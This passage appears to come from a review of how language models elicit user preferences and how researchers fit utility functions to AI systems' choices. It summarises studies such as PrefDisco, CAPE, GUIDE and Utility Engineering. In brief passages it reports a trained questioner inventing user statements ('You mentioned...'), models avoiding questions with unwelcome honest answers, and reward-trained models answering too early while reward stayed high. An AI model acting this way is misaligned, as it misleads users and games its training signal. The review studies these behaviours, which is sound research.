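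The options don't have to come from a fixed list either, because the model can write an itinerary or an explanation for one person. But this makes the expected value of information (EVOI) harder to calculate, since no program can search every possible itinerary for the best one after each possible answer.

### Two designs

In the simplest design, the language model alone decides what to ask and then gives advice. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested an early form of this, called GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for people to judge. It then predicted their answers to new cases.

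The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In six of ten comparisons, GPT-4 predicted people better after questioning them than after reading such a paragraph, and people generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Written descriptions can also be wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A later version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* reports that GATE, the questioning method, only matched existing methods on moral reasoning.

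In the other design, the language model words the questions, while a separate probability model tracks what the person probably wants and chooses what to ask. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) built such a system, OPEN, in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. A language model suggests features that might matter, a statistical program picks an informative question about them, and the language model puts it into ordinary English. In user studies, OPEN did better than earlier methods that used only one of the two components. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar design, PEBOL, in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, because they doubted that a language model alone could plan a series of questions well.

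### When the model decides what to ask

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave good grounds for that doubt in *PrefDisco*. They adapted ten existing question sets on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. A model answers the questions for simulated users, each with a hidden profile of how they like things explained, such as with little jargon and plenty of reassurance. The model may ask the user up to five questions before it answers. It scores 0 if its answer suits the user no better than a generic reply, and 100 if its answer suits them as well as one it gives when it has the full profile.

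The test ran 21 models on ten sets of questions, giving 210 combinations. In 61 (29%) of these, the average score was negative, meaning that asking the user questions had made the answers fit the user worse than a generic reply. The *PrefDisco* summary calls this 29% of attempts, but each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be quite different. OpenAI's o4-mini scored above zero on all ten sets, while o3 scored −50 on one set of logic problems. No model averaged more than 41 on any set.

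The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and conversations with more questions tended to produce better-fitting answers. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more improved the fit of answers about social situations and worsened it in mathematics and science.

Adapting to the user also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of the problems right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from trying to suit the user, and the rest from having to find out what the user wanted.

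These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying questions as rare in practice.

### Learning which preferences go together

Bose and colleagues' program, CAPE, uses the second design. It scored 80.8 on the same scale, against 68.5 for reinforcement learning. They tested it on four of the *PrefDisco* sets. Each problem has 15 criteria that the program can ask about, such as formal definitions or humour, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them. Most questions chosen at random would therefore get the reply that the user has no strong preference.

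CAPE learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences go together. It predicts the user's preference on each criterion c as

v_c = β_c · z + random error,

where z records the user's answers so far and β_c is a list of learned weights. For each of the other 14 criteria, z contains two numbers, one for whether the user has answered and one for what they said. With a constant added, that makes 29 weights per criterion, or about 12,000 for the roughly 400 criteria in the four sets. The language model trained by reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters. In both cases, GPT-4.1 wrote the final answer, so CAPE's small model replaces only the questioner.

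In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work. One asks for a conversational tone and the other rejects it. CAPE generates a question about humour for the first user and one about formal definitions for the second, and after five questions it has identified all three of each user's preferences. The reinforcement-learning model generates the same five questions for both users and identifies one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's. Across the four sets, a different answer changed CAPE's next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the reinforcement-learning model.

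Yet choosing the questions cleverly added little, since random questions did only 0.01 worse than the best rule on a five-point scale. CAPE used information gain on just one of the four sets, and on the other three it asked about the criteria whose answers were hardest to predict. How it used the answers mattered more. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned connections between preferences, asking five questions was hardly better than assuming that everyone was average.

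The CAPE paper also reports that the method needed far fewer questions than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. On two of the sets, CAPE scored higher after one question than the trained model did after 15. But on both sets, asking nothing and assuming average preferences also beat the trained model by more than ten points, so the result is better evidence that the trained model is weak than that CAPE's questions are useful.

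The larger concern is that language models invented the users. The profiles from which CAPE learned its connections came from the same source, so some of those connections may be stereotypes that real people don't fit. *PrefDisco* reports 61.5% agreement with the majority of three human annotators on which criteria were relevant to each user, where guessing would have given 50%. In earlier tests of GATE, simulated people were good substitutes for real ones on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

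Simulated users are also easier to question than real people. They follow instructions to answer briefly and consistently, while real people contradict themselves and change their minds. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. One model trained with a more talkative simulated user learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said. The simulated user went along with it, though a real person would probably have objected.

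GPT-4.1 also judged the answers it had written. It checked, for example, whether an answer had the right amount of jargon, which doesn't show whether the user understood the answer or was glad to have it. Fairly large tests with real people are practical. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers brought back 530 people from an earlier study and had each of them talk to four models side by side, to see whether people prefer models personalised to them.

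### Turning remarks into evidence

CAPE's questions cover fixed criteria and are answered with ratings. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser for investors that can also learn from ordinary remarks. It keeps 200 possible utility functions, each weighted by its plausibility. Every function is a weighted sum of dimensions such as risk tolerance, and the language model can propose new dimensions during the conversation. The model scores how strongly each remark bears on each dimension and in which direction. The program then gives more weight to the utility functions that fit the remark. The investor's answers to comparison questions update the same weights.

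We can try a simplified version of this on the cars. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. When the buyer mentions her work calls, the program multiplies the weight of each value by

exp(−k(w − 0.5))

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Here k is the strength of the evidence. If k is 3, the average of w falls from 0.5 to 0.29, so B is worth 0.71 and the adviser should recommend it. If k is 1, the average falls only to 0.42, and C is still the best choice.

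The recommendation therefore depends on how much the remark counts. Under Bayes' rule, that should depend on how much more often people who value quiet say such things than people who don't. GUIDE relies on the language model's score for this rather than an estimate from records of real conversations, and it limits how far one remark can move the weights. If the model overestimates how much a casual comment reveals, the program will be too confident.

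Tiwari and colleagues believe this form of Bayesian inference is new, but *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) had already used Bayesian updates to learn people's flight preferences from what they said when booking.

GUIDE's prior comes from a survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for rules, such as "people who own cryptocurrency tend to tolerate risk", and a developer can edit or reject each rule before the system uses it. GUIDE then asks the question expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. This criterion is a form of information gain, so it can favour a question whose answer would only reorder portfolios GUIDE would never recommend.

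Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios, with 50 runs for each investor. After one question, its average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five questions, it was 0.038, over 90% lower than either.

The test favoured GUIDE, which used Claude Opus 4.7 while the other two systems used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors' hidden utility functions were also weighted sums, as GUIDE assumes. GUIDE had a less clear advantage over Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini when these models worked alone and asked their own questions. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three.

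A version of GUIDE that asked only for comparisons between portfolios started with almost the same regret, 0.279, so the variety of questions wasn't the main reason for the early lead either. This version had the same survey-based prior and could add dimensions, and versions without these features started above 0.44. For two of the investors, the full system's regret fluctuated after the first few questions, and the simpler version did better in the end. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that some late questions disturbed estimates that were already good, which is another reason to stop early. They have not yet tested GUIDE with people.

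### Value of information in conversation

There are few public records of good advisers questioning people, so language models have little to learn from. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used EVOI to create such records in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*. Their program describes each film and each viewer with 128 numbers learned from film ratings. It keeps a probability distribution over the viewer's numbers and can ask which of several films they prefer, or whether they want something funnier than a given film. It asks the question with the highest EVOI, or recommends some films if no question has a high enough EVOI. Simulated viewers reply, sometimes mistakenly, and a language model rewrites the exchange in natural English. The resulting collection has 100,000 conversations.

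To see whether these conversations are informative, the researchers gave the language model Gemini Pro a rough profile of a viewer and part of a conversation, then asked which of two films the viewer would prefer. They compared the results with those from conversations in which two language models talked freely.

| Exchanges read | EVOI-based conversations | Free conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
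| 1 | 57.4% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 7 | 61.3% | 56.6% |

The EVOI-based conversations were more useful than the free ones by the end, though the two were equally useful midway through. Even the best result is modest, given that guessing would be right half the time. The choice should also have been fairly easy, because one film in each pair came from the top quarter of the viewer's ranking and the other from the bottom quarter. The test doesn't show whether the conversations held too little information or Gemini Pro failed to use it. Human raters rated the conversations 95% to 99% positive on qualities such as naturalness and consistency, but a natural conversation can still reveal little about what someone wants.

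*VISTA* (2026) applies an explicit model of this kind to people's values. It chooses the survey questions whose answers should most help it predict the target opinions, and it can ask some people fewer questions than others.

### Whether models update their beliefs consistently

The evidence so far suggests that many language models don't track a user's preferences well enough to make a separate probability model unnecessary. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that when a model simply reads the conversation so far, its beliefs often contradict answers it has already received. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with public weights and found departures from rational updating that checking only the final answer could miss. Larger models sometimes made predictions about a coin that were too extreme for the evidence.

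Training can help language models infer a user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that recommends flights using Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The user's utility is a weighted sum of departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what those models had learned.

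Without this training, the small model Gemma 2 9B agreed with the Bayesian program about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the flights users actually wanted, and 84% after training on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong.

The car example suggests why imperfect recommendations taught the model more than the right answers did. Suppose an agent has chosen A over B, so w is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and she now has to choose between A and a car worth 0.8. A is worth 0.75 on average, so the adviser should recommend the other car. But 40% of such agents want A, and training on what they wanted would teach the model to recommend A despite the evidence. The adviser recommends the other car in all of these cases, so training on its recommendations teaches the model to follow the evidence.

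Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the users' preferences in the models' internal activity. Both trained models represented them, but the one trained on users' true choices held more information about them than it used in its recommendations. Copying the other model's beliefs into it improved its recommendations, though they remained worse than the other model's. So a model may represent roughly what a user wants and still give advice that doesn't follow from it.

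The 69% and 84% figures come from simulated users who always chose the flight they liked best. When three of a user's choices were random, both trained models agreed with the Bayesian program less often, though a single random choice made no clear difference. All these models were also small. Stronger models may update better, but an adviser can't judge that from how fluent their output is.

### Teaching a model when to ask

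A model can also use the results of practice conversations to learn when to ask questions. *Let Me Clarify* describes one method that scores possible questions by the accuracy of the final answer, then trains the model to ask the better ones and only when necessary. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't show which question helped, so *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a separate reward for the information gained from each question. The models trained with this reward had 3 and 7 billion parameters and could ask up to three questions. GPT-4o played the user and had access to exactly what that user meant.

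High rewards can hide bad timing. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a user means, which may take several questions. In one run of a common reinforcement learning method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three, yet its average reward was still 0.881. A second reinforcement learning method earned 0.918, but it asked the right number of questions less often than a model that had only learned from examples:

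| Questions needed | Learned from examples | Second reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 65% |
| 3 | 67% | 34% |

Training on a reward may therefore make a model worse at judging when it knows enough, unless the reward counts the timing itself.

### How people respond to questions

In the human study in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question, and were most open to questions when they wanted advice or help with something creative. A small study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) suggests that reactions to questions vary more from person to person than from task to task. If so, an adviser has to learn how much questioning each user will tolerate, rather than apply the same penalty per question to everyone.

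Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For instance, an answer might recommend a lock that people could install themselves, as they had wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

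| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They were also more likely to accept an answer with a fault in a part the questions had covered (60%) than one with a fault elsewhere (43%).

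Some of this is a reasonable response to better answers. The assistant used people's replies to questions, while people who were asked none got options chosen at random and so had more to object to. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of a better fit from the effect of having answered questions. But a better fit doesn't easily explain why people who had answered questions pointed out only 23% of the faults in the parts they had discussed, compared with 37% of the faults in other parts.

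EVOI omits this effect because it assumes that a question doesn't change how carefully the agent checks the advice. If one answer in ten is faulty and the questions caused the whole difference in the table, the chance that a user accepts a faulty answer unchanged would rise from 3.9% to 5.2%. Questions that otherwise raised expected utility by 0.01 would then lower it overall if an unnoticed fault reduced utility by more than about 0.77, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. A mistake about a medicine could be that serious, though few mistakes about a smart lock are.

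## Learning the utilities of AI systems from their choices

The agent whose utilities are uncertain can also be an AI system. Researchers study the utilities of language models mostly to predict what they will do, especially when they act for someone with little supervision. Language models are convenient to study because a researcher can ask the same model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation. The model doesn't tire, and its earlier answers can't affect its later ones the way they do when people construct their preferences during an interview.

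So far, there is strong evidence that a utility function fitted to a model's choices can predict similar choices, mixed evidence that it can predict behaviour in new settings, and little evidence that it can explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, to estimate the probability of each answer.

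They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is again the bell-curve function. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer x 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

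With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, but the researchers needed only about 9,000. Their program starts with random pairs and fits a first set of utilities. It then selects pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, and fits the utilities again. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random. The method resembles choosing pairs by information gain, since the answer is hardest to predict when two outcomes nearly tie. The expected value of information would not help choose pairs here, because there is no recommendation to improve.

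Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferences on held-out pairs 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% when they applied the same procedure to random answers. Accuracy rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, more capable models came closer to valuing each lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, which a ranking of outcomes alone wouldn't require.

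In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved in different religions, animal species and countries. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%. Some comparisons were probably easy because one option saved many more lives, but accuracy on policies, which involved no such numbers, was almost as high at 92.1%.

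### Option order, wording and indifference

When GPT-4o has no firm preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how the models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each outcome, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices much better.

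But a habit of choosing by position can also hide a weak preference. Suppose a model has w = 0.52 in the car example, so car A is worth 0.04 more to it than car B, and under the logistic model with β = 20 it chooses A 69% of the time. If being listed first makes either car seem worth 0.1 more, the model chooses A 94% of the time when A comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 59%, so an observer who just averages the two orders will underestimate the preference.

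*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the effect of position separately. When 20 models chose which of two questions to answer, six had a bias strong enough that they would choose one position at least 76% of the time between otherwise equal options.

The way a question is presented can also affect a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages and different phrasings and option labels,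 and when the prompts included typing errors or long passages of unrelated computer code.

Both findings can be right, because outcomes with similar utilities can switch order between wordings even when the correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes is high. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each outcome's utility. The utilities from two wordings will have a correlation of about 0.96, but two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.1 will appear in the wrong order under more than a third of wordings.

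This matters for the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this number from curves fitted to many choices. For each country, they assumed that saving N lives has utility a · ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

exp((b₁ − b₂) / a).

The rate therefore grows exponentially with the gap in utility. If a is 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, and a change in wording that moved the gap by only 0.14 would double or halve the rate.

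Khan and colleagues also report that the ranking of countries did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent. Averaging over both orders can't fully resolve this problem. Suppose a model is nearly indifferent between saving a life in two countries, but chooses the same country 99 times in 100. A random-utility model will assign the two outcomes very different utilities, because it infers the strength of a preference from how consistent the choices are. The fitted utilities will still predict the next forced choice, but they will predict poorly what the model would do if it could split the money equally.

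Letting models give neutral answers can leave few choices from which to infer their values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models state in the abstract with their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and in some versions lets them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Its rankings leave out these neutral answers, so if a model answered "depends" in 90 of 100 comparisons, the model's ranking would be based on only the other ten.

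### Choices that the model has to carry out

In all these experiments the model only names an outcome, and nothing happens as a result. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) contrast the principles that models state with their decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled the trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the second question is just as hypothetical as the first.

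Their own experiments required each model to choose one of two tasks and then do it. In one experiment, the model chose between processing a shorter list and a longer one. At the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one from the comparison group about 14% of the time.

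More capable models again had fewer cyclic preferences. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it weakened only to −0.60 without the six models that had strong position biases. For a set of professional tasks, excluding models with strong position biases weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. So the link between capability and coherence also appears in choices with real consequences, but the evidence is weaker for work tasks than for questions.

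Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect the quality of a model's work as well as its choices between two options. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome ranked either high or low in that model's fitted utilities. Three language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

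| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance, and larger gaps in utility made no difference. The models could write better when told to, and the judges could see the improvement, so the test could have detected extra effort. The result is strong evidence against assuming that a language model will work harder for outcomes it prefers.

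The harmful outcomes did affect the quality of the models' work, but they were not part of the fitted rankings. The researchers chose them as causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose. In three of the four sets of ranked outcomes, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives. The experiment therefore does not show whether fitted utilities could predict when a model will do worse work for a cause it opposes.

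Fitted utilities seem to predict some less artificial choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A forecaster could reasonably use fitted utilities to predict what a model will pick or recommend, but not how much effort it will put into a task.

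### From questionnaires to games

As in the prenatal example, a choice with uncertain results shows what an agent values only if we know its beliefs about the risks. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model for both its probabilities and its decision, then estimate the utilities that best explain its decisions. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever it gives a disease a probability above 20% is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found only moderate coherence.

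Games add another player's response. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They first fitted utilities to the models' answers on 15 sets of standard choice questions, such as how to divide money with someone. Then they had the same models play three games about sharing costs or resources, in 500 scenarios each. The utility function gives weights to money, equality and the environment, and the money part is

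(1 − θ) · own payoff + θ · partner's payoff.

θ was about 0.5 for all three models in the questionnaires but close to 0 in the games. Suppose each token a model contributes to a common fund returns 0.4 tokens to it and 0.8 to its partner. Contributing a token then costs the model 0.6 and gives its partner 0.8, so on money alone the model should contribute if θ is above about 0.43. A model with the θ estimated from the questionnaires would therefore contribute, while one with θ near 0 would keep its tokens. In the final rounds, where planning ahead no longer matters, all three models kept more for themselves in every game than we would predict from their questionnaire answers.

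The prompts told the models exactly how their partners would play, so mistaken beliefs about the partner are an unlikely explanation. Presenting a situation as a game may lead a language model to compete, in which case its utilities depend on the presentation as well as the outcomes.

Predictions from one game to another worked better, as models fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others. Not all of this success is due to utilities, because Abels and colleagues also carried over their estimates of how far ahead each AI system planned, how often it repeated its last action and how often it chose at random.

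Instructions changed the fitted utilities considerably. The researchers gave the models 24 descriptions of what to care about, and the weights inferred from the games usually correlated closely with them (0.87 to 0.92). But when they told the models to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it, which should have been 1, was 0.99 in one game and only 0.42 in another. A forecaster therefore needs to know a model's instructions and to have seen how it follows them in a similar setting.

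### Inferring what training rewarded

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model that scores replies. Inverse reinforcement learning can work back from a trained model's replies to an estimate of what that process rewarded. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, after training them to avoid toxic language. They looked for a reward of the form

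R(reply) = weights · h(reply) + constant,

where h is the list of numbers with which a language model represents the reply internally. Their program adjusts the weights to give non-toxic replies from the trained model higher rewards than toxic replies from the original one, with a double penalty for getting a pair the wrong way round.

The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. New models trained with these rewards did about as well as the original trained models, or better, on tests of toxicity. But the researchers already knew the training objective and used it to choose toxic and non-toxic examples, which an auditor who didn't know the objective couldn't have done. The recovered rewards also classified text slightly better than the reward model used in training, so they are useful but don't exactly reproduce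 the original reward and its mistakes.

*IR³* (2026) uses a comparison that doesn't depend on labelling replies as good or bad. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each reply by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward:

P(reply after training) = P(reply before training) · exp(R) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reply that became twice as likely therefore has a reward ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than a reply to the same prompt whose probability didn't change. In practice, the method mixes one reply from the trained model with several from the original and learns scores that pick out the trained model's reply. It thus estimates what training changed, and can miss any tendency that the original model already had. Since Z can differ from one prompt to another, the scores don't show whether a reply to one prompt earned more than a reply to another.

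The identifiability problem remains. Suppose every non-toxic reply in the evidence is also short. Training might have rewarded politeness, brevity or both. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore uses Bayesian inference to find a posterior over reward functions rather than a single function. It compares replies from a trained model and a baseline model, and uses the logistic model for the probability that one reply is better. In this example, the posterior would give substantial probability to both explanations, and the auditor could then test the model with prompts that call for long, polite replies. The method also checks whether the posterior is trustworthy and whether the inferred reward is useful for shaping a model's behaviour.

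### Do fitted utilities explain behaviour?

Fitted utilities can predict a model's choices even if the model never calculates utilities, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own method. To show that utilities explain a model's behaviour, researchers would need evidence that something like utilities helps produce that behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for such evidence in the models' internal activity. They trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the activity produced by the outcome's description. The formula predicted the smallest models' preferences with near-chance accuracy, but it predicted larger models' preferences almost as accurately as the fitted utilities themselves did. Large models therefore contain information about which outcomes they will choose. This doesn't show that they use the information in other tasks, and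 the writing experiment suggests that they often don't.

Changing the utilities would be a better test. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open questions matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before this training, and matched the highest option under its new utilities 30.0% of the time afterwards. That could mean the open answers changed with the utilities, but many of the highest-utility options may have stayed the same.

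A more direct experiment would alter only the internal activity that represents an outcome's value, then check whether the model's choices, advice and actions all change as the utility function predicts. Tsvilodub and colleagues did something similar when they copied one model's beliefs about a user into another. If a similar change to a model's own utilities altered its forced choices but not its play in a game, the utilities would explain little beyond those choices.
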